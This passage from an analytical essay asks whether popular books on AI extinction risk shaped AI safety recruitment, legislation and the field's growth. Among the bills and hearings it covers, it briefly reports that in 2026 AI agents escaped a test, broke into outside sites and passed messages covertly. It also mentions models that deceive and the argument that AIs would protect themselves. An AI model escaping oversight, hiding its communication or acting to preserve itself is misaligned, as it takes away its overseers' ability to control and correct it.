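Specialists focused more on the argument. Kraus (2025) argued in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book relied on claims that remain open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, chose the book as their target in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* because they thought it came closer than anything else to a standard statement of the case for catastrophe. They objected that no evidence could count against such a case.

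Some of the most damaging criticism came from within the field. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, a rationalist who takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously, focuses on the book's claim that humanity will have only one chance to align a superintelligence. She thinks this depends on AI advancing so suddenly that no lessons from weaker systems will still apply. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, researchers can practise on those systems and correct their mistakes. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the sudden jump. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his argument did not need one, but Collier was not persuaded.

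Collier also questions how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence about modern AI. They argue that because developers train today's systems rather than design them piece by piece, the systems will acquire strange goals nobody can control. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he still expected programmers to build AI by hand. He and Soares could answer that the danger does not depend on how anyone builds the system, but Collier asks why they then devote so much of the book to how today's systems are built.

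### Whether the message put allies off

Collier's review also bears on recruitment. She thinks the book implies that most other AI safety researchers are fools whose projects cannot help, and she quotes a passage comparing the more optimistic ones to alchemists. She says MIRI has become increasingly isolated within the field that Yudkowsky founded. Its proposals add to that isolation. The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands. More mainstream safety organisations, she writes, think such a rule is impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy.

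If she is right, the book could discourage the people most likely to do alignment research. Computer science students might conclude from it that the field's work is useless, or avoid the subject because they assume anyone worried about AI shares the authors' extreme views. In interviews, McLean had already heard the complaint that extreme views put people off AI safety. None of this proves that the field has lost any researchers because of the book.

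Some allies recommended the book despite their disagreements with it, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who were both less certain than its authors. In his *Book review*, Mowshowitz considered the book's conclusion only "probably true", but thought the core ideas would be new to most potential readers, including many of those who mattered most. He judged the book by how well it would inform the public, while Collier objected to promoting an argument she thought was badly made.

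In a prepublication interview with Yudkowsky and Soares for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky conceded that the book's message might turn some people off, but said that someone had to describe what was happening and see how the world responded. In the book's online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he and Soares cite its endorsements from former national security officials as evidence that blunt language can work. The endorsements surprised MIRI. *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* says that its author had believed many people privately took the danger seriously but few would say so in public, and now suspected that more were willing than it had seemed.

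These endorsements are reasonable evidence that a blunt title does not scare off every respectable supporter, but they are poor evidence of its overall effect, because MIRI sought them out and people who disliked the book had no reason to provide one. MIRI has since also tried a gentler approach with AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will become more willing to consider the risk of extinction.

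Collier thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky "in some way or another". That is a much larger share than the 11% who named his writing in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, but she is also counting people he influenced indirectly. He had earned his reputation as a recruiter before he published a trade book. She advises newcomers who want to understand his argument to read his old blog posts, which are free, instead of the new book.

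## Whether the books changed what governments did

MIRI wanted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to help persuade governments to halt AI development, so political influence matters more to its authors than recruitment. A book might lead an official to mention it, a legislature to give its author a hearing, or a government to pass a law or spend money that it otherwise would not have. Mentions and hearings require little of a politician and are easy to document. Both have happened, but nobody has clearly traced a law or a budget to any of the seven trade books.

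### From *Superintelligence* to the Bletchley summit

The idea of superintelligent machines reached official reports about two years after Bostrom's book came out. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described how machines might design better machines until they far surpassed humans. The committee responsible concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. That month, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the British government to set up a standing commission on AI, but thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field.

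Bostrom may have helped bring the subject to these officials' attention, but Musk, who had argued for regulation to President Obama in person, and the rapid progress of deep learning may have helped too. The scenario was already fifty years old by then. It did not change policy in 2016.

Congress took more interest in 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for several months. At a hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman a passage from Altman's 2015 blog post that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The passage warned of a threat to humanity's existence, but Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

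Stuart Russell testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023, almost four years after *Human Compatible* came out. The other witnesses were Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Neither had written a trade book about AI risk, so the senators were evidently not choosing witnesses on the basis of popular books. Russell's textbook or his research centre would have been reason enough to invite him.

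That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Three years later they were still working together, pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Russell's testimony may therefore have had a lasting effect on two senators, but they had also heard similar warnings from Altman, Amodei and Bengio, and their bill was still awaiting a vote in 2026.

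The British government went further in November 2023, when it held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced a permanent institute to test advanced models. There is no clear evidence that a book prompted either decision. There were several more immediate causes that spring. FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, Hinton left Google to speak freely, and leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of these people had read Bostrom or Russell years earlier, so the books may have contributed indirectly, but the release of ChatGPT explains much better why the government acted in 2023 and not in 2015 or 2020.

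### Canada's study of superintelligence

On 17 September 2025, the day after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale in the United States, the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons agreed to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. But Luc Thériault, the member who proposed the study, gave a reason other than the book. He said in committee on 26 November that a statement by Hinton, Bengio and other leading figures in AI "blew me away" (Canadian House of Commons, 2025).

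Thériault seems to have merged two statements. He named the "Statement on Superintelligence", an open letter that came out in October, after the committee had agreed to the study. But he then paraphrased the 2023 statement on extinction, which another speaker had quoted a few minutes earlier. His memory of the details was unreliable, but both texts were short, free and signed by famous scientists.

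Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was the speaker who had quoted it. He testified to the committee that Canada could not stop the race to superintelligence alone, but could start a global conversation about it and ask the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. He also explained instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Bostrom's old argument about why machines would protect themselves. He cited Hinton, Bengio, Musk, Altman and Amodei to show that people outside MIRI were also concerned.

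At least one legislator, Thériault, said he had read MIRI's proposal for an "off-switch", which Bourgon described as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict AI development if governments ever chose to. Thériault spent part of his time asking about the proposal, which is a policy document, not a trade book.

The committee heard from many people with similar views. Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, appeared at a later meeting alongside a colleague from FLI and David Krueger. On another day, the Canadian House of Commons heard from two leaders of Conjecture, an AI safety company, one of whom also helped found the campaign group ControlAI. A Canadian Senate committee invited Hinton, and its chair introduced him as a Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, according to the Senate of Canada.

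Unlike MIRI, ControlAI had no bestseller to promote, yet it has appeared before four Canadian parliamentary committees. It also reports that one employee, Samuel Buteau, briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026 alone. That number is self-reported and is evidence only that the meetings took place, but it shows that a group could meet many politicians by asking for appointments. MIRI might have secured its own invitation without the book, although a recent bestseller is unlikely to have hurt its chances.

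### The book in Congress

In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing. He recommended it and complained that AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised. MIRI listed this among the highlights of the book's publicity. One supporter thought it justified publishing a physical book, since a politician could not have held up a series of blog posts in the same way.

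Sherman already believed AI was dangerous before the book came out. Much earlier, he had called "engineered intelligence", meaning the creation of minds superior to human ones, "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". The book gave him a prop and a memorable title, which could still be useful if they drew other members' attention to the subject, but there is no evidence that they did.

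Sherman has also proposed a bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. His office says it would fund research into detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems, through a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. To support the proposal, his office cites research published in *Nature* on models that deceive and cheat, and predictions by Altman and others.

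Other members had become alarmed before the book came out. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article about a House hearing in June 2025, said lawmakers now understood the subject in a way that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said at the hearing that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe.

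Yudkowsky and Soares more plausibly influenced Senator Bernie Sanders. By March 2026 they had joined other researchers in briefing him on superintelligence, and he published a video of the meeting. According to MIRI, he hosted an online forum on 30 April on the "existential threat" of AI and the need for international cooperation. In August he wrote to the heads of three leading AI companies, asking them to pause. Obeidallah (2026), in *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity*, quotes his demand: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control."

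That is close to what MIRI wants, and Sanders had met the book's authors only months before. But the reason he gave in the letter was that stories of companies losing control of their technology were appearing almost every day. Other events could also have prompted him. Anthropic had called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had made a related appeal in July.

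Sanders also had political reasons to oppose the industry. In the spring he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* treats the proposal as part of a wider populist movement. Obeidallah cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed data centres being built nearby. People can object to a data centre over its electricity use or its owners' tax breaks without having any view on superintelligence. It is therefore hard to say how much of Sanders's campaign came from Yudkowsky and Soares, though the briefing may well have sharpened his language about extinction.

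Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, set for 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated one of the summer's break-ins. The date was exactly a year after the American release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Sanders gave the recent incident and the dangers of AI as his reasons for the meeting. Tegmark was more likely included for his work at FLI and his many public warnings than for his book, which was nine years old by then.

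### Copies sent to Congress

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recently had someone take copies of its book to all 535 congressional offices, and a supporter suggested that MIRI consider doing something similar. Someone who knew Washington replied that organisations there do this very often, and that many of the copies end up in charity shops and the small free libraries outside people's houses. This person owned a copy of a book by a Microsoft executive that still had the letter to the congressman inside.

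Congressional staff, who do much of the reading for members, have little time to read such gifts. An advocate for AI legislation estimated that the average staffer could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. At 250 words a minute, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes about four hours to read, so a staffer who spent all of that time on the book would need 8 to 12 years to finish it. The estimate was a rough guess, and it predates the events of summer 2026, which must have increased the time that many offices spend on AI. But a figure for copies delivered would still be almost no evidence of how many people in Congress had read the book.

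Meetings are a more common way than books to reach congressional staff. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group that closed for lack of money, held more than 400 meetings in two years and persuaded three congressional offices to change the wording of draft bills. These successes were modest and were reported by an interested party, but they could in principle be checked by comparing the drafts, and no similar record connects a trade book to the text of a bill.

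### What prompted the bills of 2026

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several laws for frontier AI (the most advanced models). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider three of them serious: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds two narrower bills whose sponsors were unusually clear about what had prompted the legislation.

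| Bill | Sponsors | Main proposal | Reasons sponsors have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Models breaking out of tests, experts' warnings, and companies writing their own rules |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Warnings from experts and company heads, and rogue AI agents |
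| FRONTIER Act | Trahan, and originally Obernolte | Independent evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Rapid progress in AI, catastrophic risk, and clear rules for developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Power for the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides and colleagues | Federal monitoring of AI systems that develop their successors | The July statement by AI company employees |

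None of these bills was law by 4 December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described Senate proposals from Kennedy, Hawley and Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, and reported that no vote on any of them was expected.

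No sponsor appears to have credited a book. The fullest set of explanations is in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Don Beyer, also a Democrat, pointed to recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Celeste Maloy, a Republican, thought companies should have to show they had prepared properly before releasing their most powerful systems.

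In September, about three months before he introduced the MONITOR Act, Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in his state of California. He would therefore have started around the time of ChatGPT's release. Two days later, in *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind* (Schiff, 2026), he cited a warning from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could destroy humanity within a decade.

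The original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act sounded much less frightened. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican, on the need to keep pace with AI without undermining American innovation. He wanted to protect people from catastrophic risk, but also to keep the United States ahead and give developers clear rules, which is far from the case for shutting the industry down.

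A sponsor's failure to mention a book is weak evidence that it had no influence, because politicians seldom say in press releases what they have read. A bill may also look more urgent as a response to the news than to a year-old book. Still, legislators do sometimes name the text that prompted them. Rep. Whitesides's office states that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, a short July statement in which AI company employees asked the American government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. That statement therefore has a documented connection to a bill within months of its publication, while no trade book has one, even after as long as 13 years.

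### The summer's break-ins

The most obvious cause of the new urgency was that AI models had broken into real organisations' systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" incident, in which its models had got out of a test and reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Stan, they also took over a German wiki for two months, and six research groups later reported that the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages.

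Legislators responded quickly to OpenAI's disclosure of a hack. Within days, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the AI Kill Switch Act. Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, said in August that continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Common Dreams reported that two other House members named their bill the Stop Rogue AI Act.

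But the incidents can't explain all of Congress's interest, because some of it came earlier. At a House roundtable in April, members of both parties raised worries ranging from fake pornography to "destruction", a word from the headline of *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Rep. Min's office website. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had an AI bill under discussion, and President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government evaluations of new models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been out for more than six months by then and could have contributed, as could the models' growing abilities, the companies' own warnings and several years of advocacy.

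The book may have helped indirectly. When OpenAI's agents broke out, many politicians described the event as a loss of control over AI rather than an ordinary security failure that engineers would fix. Yudkowsky and Soares had taught their readers to think about such behaviour in this way, and the book and its publicity plausibly made the interpretation more familiar. However, Hinton, Bengio and the company heads had been offering the same interpretation since 2023, and politicians cite them far more often.

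On 16 September a coalition that included FLI and Consumer Reports also cited the summer's incidents, along with several whistleblowers, in a letter asking Senate leaders for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies (ARI, 2026). Companies lobbied too. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both sides could give a busy legislative office specific wording to put into law, whereas a reader of *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible* would have to work out the wording alone.

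### State laws

Three American states have gone further than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced AI. The dates largely rule out the 2025 book as an influence on the California and New York legislatures. California's passed its bill a few days before the book went on sale, and New York's had passed one in June 2025. Both governors signed after the book came out, so the publicity could at most have made them slightly more willing to sign.

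The older books had more time to influence state legislators, their advisers and the groups that lobbied for these laws. A legislative aide who read *The Precipice* in 2020 might have helped write one of the laws five years later. Researchers could ask the people who drafted the bills what first interested them in AI risk, but no such study appears to exist.

### Opinion polls

Books could also influence governments through voters. *Transformer* published a poll in December 2026 in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. The poll came more than a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published and a few months after the break-ins, so it cannot show how the book affected public opinion.

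No national poll appears to have been designed to compare opinion just before and just after the launch of any of the seven books. The nearest equivalent is the survey that MIRI publicised from Soares's Harvard talk. But people who choose to attend a talk about a book are not typical voters, and a change measured as they leave may not last.

Even a well-timed national poll would probably miss the effect of reading a book. If a book sold 250,000 copies in a country with 260 million adults, a poll of 1,000 adults would include about one buyer, who might not have read it. Any noticeable shift in opinion after the launch would almost certainly come from television interviews, podcasts and news coverage, or from something else that happened in the same weeks. To separate these causes, a pollster would need to question the same people before and after the launch and ask which interviews and articles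 they had come across.

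## Whether the field would have grown without the books

The effect of popular books on the growth of AI safety is hard to isolate because so much else changed over the same decade. After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, AI improved enormously, donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars, and training programmes began to pay people to learn the work. Any of these could have enlarged the field without a bestseller. They happened at different times, though, so their dates provide some evidence of which mattered most.

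### How fast the field grew

Nobody has counted the field the same way every year, so the table combines the most usable estimates. These come from several people and cover slightly different groups.

| Date | Estimate | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 5 | People working full-time on alignment |
| End of 2016 | 11–14 | Technical safety researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain |
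| 2017 | About 30 | Technical safety researchers |
| 2020 | About 50 | Technical safety researchers |
| 2022 | 100–300 | Technical safety researchers |
| 2025 | About 600 | Technical safety researchers |
| 2025 | About 500 | People in AI policy, governance and advocacy |

The 2014 figure is the most reliable. MIRI put it at fewer than five. In an interview from around the time his book came out, which the Oxford Martin School posted, Bostrom guessed six. For 2016, Farquhar's article for AI Impacts lists seven researchers at MIRI, three or four at DeepMind, and roughly one each at OpenAI and Google Brain. The table's total for that year leaves out academics with FLI grants, who were spread across dozens of small projects.

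Later figures depend heavily on who is counted. The 2025 totals come from a list of organisations, with a guess at how many people at each work on safety. The list gives Russell's centre at Berkeley 10 researchers, though a member of the centre would say 18. It also enters one organisation twice and omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, looked mainly at AI companies and thought the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. There appears to be no count for 2026 like the 2025 one.

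These errors are too small to hide the main pattern. The number of technical researchers rose by about 45 between 2014 and 2020, and by about 550 over the next five years. More than 90% of the technical jobs that existed in 2025 therefore appeared at least six years after *Superintelligence*. Policy, governance and advocacy grew from at most 100 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2025.

Conference papers date the later growth more precisely. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers, defined as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size over the period, but that alone would have raised the 2025 count to only about 100. Safety's share of all papers grew from 0.5%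 in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

### What the growth followed

Without the duplicate, the 2025 list has 69 technical research groups, four of which were founded before 2012. The table lists the founding dates of the other 65 alongside events that might explain them.

| Years | Technical groups founded | Advances in AI | Money and jobs | Trade books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 0 | A neural network wins the leading image-recognition contest | | *Our Final Invention* |
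| 2014–15 | 1 | | Musk's gift to FLI | *Superintelligence* |
| 2016–17 | 6 | AlphaGo beats a top Go player | Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority | *Life 3.0* |
| 2018–19 | 2 | GPT-2 | | *Human Compatible* |
| 2020–21 | 12 | GPT-3 | Tallinn gives much more | *The Precipice*, *The Alignment Problem* |
| 2022–23 | 24 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The FTX Future Fund opens and collapses | None |
| 2024 to September 2025 | 20 | | Coefficient Giving expands its grants | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

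The list is skewed towards recent years because it leaves out most groups that have closed. Some of its dates are also approximate. For example, it lists OpenAI under 2016, although the founders announced the company in December 2015.

Advances in AI do not explain the early years very well on their own. The image-recognition result came in 2012, yet two years later the field still had only about five people. It began to grow after *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift, which came within about six months of each other. This timing is the best evidence from the dates that Bostrom's book mattered. However, people need time to act on a scientific advance. David Krueger, for example, decided to join a deep learning group in 2012 but had to study before he could contribute. The early growth was also small, so a few people's decisions could account for most of it.

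AlphaGo's win in March 2016 came too late to explain FLI's grants or the founding of OpenAI. It may have encouraged the researchers who joined DeepMind's safety group at the end of that year. But the list has only two groups from 2018 and 2019, so neither AlphaGo nor *Life 3.0* led to a lasting increase in new groups.

The pace changed in 2021 and 2022, when people founded 23 groups, most of them before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. GPT-3, two trade books and a large increase in Tallinn's giving had all arrived by then. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also began to pay for AI safety work. These events were so close together that we can't tell from their dates alone which of them led people to found the new groups.

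Timelines Wiki records that people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and that Paul Christiano left at about the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was already involved before 2014, so no book from 2020 could have brought him into the field, but one might have recruited some of the younger people the new organisations hired.

FTX, a large source of money for the field, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out. The number of new groups fell from 14 in 2022 to 10 in 2023, even though public attention to AI was far greater, and then rose to 15 in 2024. The dip could be chance, but it fits the view that attention alone does not create research jobs.

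Safety papers increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025. None of the seven trade books came out between the end of 2020 and September 2025, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. That was too late to contribute to the increase, because researchers submit conference papers months in advance. The older books could have had a delayed effect, since someone who read *The Alignment Problem* in 2020 and then began a doctorate might well have been publishing by 2024. But such readers would have finished their training at different times, so their papers would have increased gradually rather than eightfold in two years.

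Language models are a more direct explanation, because they gave researchers something to experiment on. Burden et al. similarly credit deep learning with turning a largely theoretical subject into an increasingly empirical one. In Silva's data, 72% of safety papers are about three topics: how to interpret a model's internal workings, how to attack it to find weaknesses, and how to train it to behave well. Only 14 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, although machines that deceive their makers are prominent in the popular books.

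Public attention to AI cannot be the full explanation either. ChatGPT also drew attention to discrimination, privacy and other concerns of AI ethics, yet ethics stayed at 5–7% of conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety had richer donors, and AI companies hired safety researchers because they wanted the research for their own products. The books may have helped win over some of those donors, as *Superintelligence* did with Holden Karnofsky. If so, money and books are not wholly separate explanations.

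### Jobs and training places

A reader who wants to do alignment research needs someone to train and employ them. In summer 2015 MIRI held six workshops and a fellows programme for computer scientists and mathematicians. By mid-July two new researchers had agreed to join its team of three. Someone who had just read *Superintelligence* could apply, and MIRI was short of suitable people, so a few more readers could make a visible difference.

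By 2026, AI safety had too few places for beginners. An estimated 2,000–2,500 people were due to finish technical fellowships that year, about twice as many as worked in the entire field in 2025. But many of these fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

A book that attracts more applicants to an oversubscribed training programme may not add researchers to the field. Suppose a programme has 30 places and 1,000 applicants, and a bestseller brings in 100 more who are equally good. About three of the book's readers will win places, and each can truthfully say that the book led them to apply. But they displace three other applicants, so the programme still trains 30 people. The field gains only if the readers are better than the people they displace, or if donors respond to the extra applicants by paying for more places.

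Experienced people are much scarcer than beginners, and organisations have trouble finding senior researchers who can supervise them and managers who can run a growing institute. Hiring one such person can create places for several juniors, so a book that persuaded a few established scientists or executives to change careers might do more for the field's growth than one that inspired hundreds of students. Trade books are reasonably suited to this, since they can reach people long after they have left university and its student groups. There seem to be no figures for how often books prompt such career changes.

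### Whether someone else would have made the case

If Bostrom had not written *Superintelligence*, other people would still have warned about AI. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* had already been published, and Stuart Russell had started to speak publicly in 2013. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article by Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, made much the same argument in spring 2014. It used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce the subject and explained Good's idea of machines that improve themselves. It also complained that humanity was acting as if an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades and people had simply promised to leave the lights on.

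These authors already knew the institutes working on AI risk. Their article named four of them, CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI, and the University of Cambridge (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. Bostrom's book was not yet on sale when the article appeared. A network that could get Hawking to sign a warning would probably have held a conference and looked for donors without the book.

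Other people had reached similar conclusions independently. Timelines Wiki lists a 2004 book by the legal scholar Richard Posner that discussed the danger at some length, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about machines whose actions their makers could not predict or reverse, and Russell later cited him. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists prominent AI researchers who had raised the issue, in response to the claim that real experts were unconcerned. Because so many people had reached the idea, it would probably have survived even if Bostrom had written about something else.

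Some journalists at the time credited the alarm to someone other than Bostrom. Scientific American traced the warnings from Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk to Tegmark's founding of FLI. That cannot explain all of Musk's warnings, since Demis Hassabis had already alarmed him in 2012, but it shows how easily someone else could get the credit.

The strongest reply is that few of these warnings had much effect on who did the research. Hawking and his co-authors themselves wrote that little serious work was under way outside the four institutes. Barrat's book is an especially useful comparison because it had a similar message and came out less than a year before Bostrom's. Karnofsky does not mention it among the things that changed his mind, and Musk and Altman chose *Superintelligence* when they recommended a book on the subject.

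Bostrom had two advantages over Barrat: a post at Oxford and a much more detailed argument. In an article posted by the Oxford Martin School, he told the interviewer that a "crackpot factor" had long kept academics away from the field. The New Yorker credits him with bringing order to ideas that might never have survived outside the "half-crazy Internet". A newspaper article by famous scientists can tell readers that a problem exists, but a scholarly book can also explain the possible solutions and why each might fail, which gives sceptical experts specific arguments to answer. Karnofsky changed his mind partly because sceptics did not answer those arguments well.

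Russell could have brought the same standing and detail to the subject, and eventually did in *Human Compatible*. The argument that someone else would have filled Bostrom's role is therefore more convincing for the long run than for 2014. Without Bostrom, a book of comparable authority might not have appeared until 2019, although Russell might also have written his sooner.

How much a delay of that kind would have mattered depends on what limits the field's growth. In a field of five, one more researcher is a 20% increase. If fields grow mainly because researchers train other researchers, that increase persists, and a field that would have had 300 people in 2022 has 360. If jobs and money set the limit, donors and companies pay for 300 people either way and the early advantage disappears. The first years look more like the first case, since Open Philanthropy could hardly have funded an academic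 centre without someone like Russell to run it. By 2022, when several large donors were competing to fund groups, money probably mattered more.

### Experiments on readers and audiences

Historical arguments of this kind can never be conclusive, because nobody can rerun 2014 without the book. But researchers can show a warning to some people and measure what changes. Several have done this, mostly with short texts or talks, and measured the effects on opinions rather than careers.

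The closest thing to a test of a trade book is a survey taken at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising objections and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

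The respondents already put a high probability on disaster before Soares began. Their median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, was in the 40–60% range before and the 60–80% range afterwards. The shift in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because the mean rose by only about six percentage points and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer and six a lower one.

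Newcomers' estimates changed most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the idea that a book has the most to offer people who are new to the argument, though the groups were very small.

The survey had no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares did not contact anyone later, so the change may have faded within a week. The audience was also poorly suited to studying recruitment. It included only 13 students, the same number as retirees, and the survey had no question about whether people were considering a new career.

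Shorter messages have weaker effects, and the format can matter as much as the argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a survey in which Americans read arguments for AI risk and said how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Respondents found all the arguments about equally compelling, including one that served only as a control. Appeals to expert opinion, which campaigners constantly rely on, did worst. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control did better than those about dangerous new machines with goals of their own, the main subject of *Superintelligence*.

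Adding counterarguments reversed the result, with more people lowering their estimate than raising it. AI Impacts admitted some embarrassment about this and suggested that future surveys also answer each objection. Without the objections, the average estimate rose by only 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. A book might do better than a paragraph because its author has hundreds of pages to answer objections, but readers also meet objections later, in reviews and conversations where the author cannot reply.

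*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which subjects were most likely to move people to act. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is discouraging for a campaign that needs mass support, but it is weaker evidence about recruitment. A field of a thousand people can grow quickly if one reader in ten thousand is deeply affected, and a survey of 1,063 people would probably include no such readers.

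Field's randomised reading test had the most rigorous design, but it was small and found no measurable change in experts' beliefs. None of these four studies tracked whether people took new jobs. The closest evidence on careers is still Vael Gates's finding that about a dozen researchers did something new at work after an hour-long interview about AI risk.

Giving books to students at random could provide a much better test. Suppose 2,000 students ask for *The Alignment Problem* and an organiser has 1,000 copies. The organiser could hold a lottery, ask all 2,000 students five years later what work they do, and compare those who received a copy with those who didn't. Counting the copies handed out cannot replace this comparison, because students who ask for such a book are already more likely than others to enter the field.

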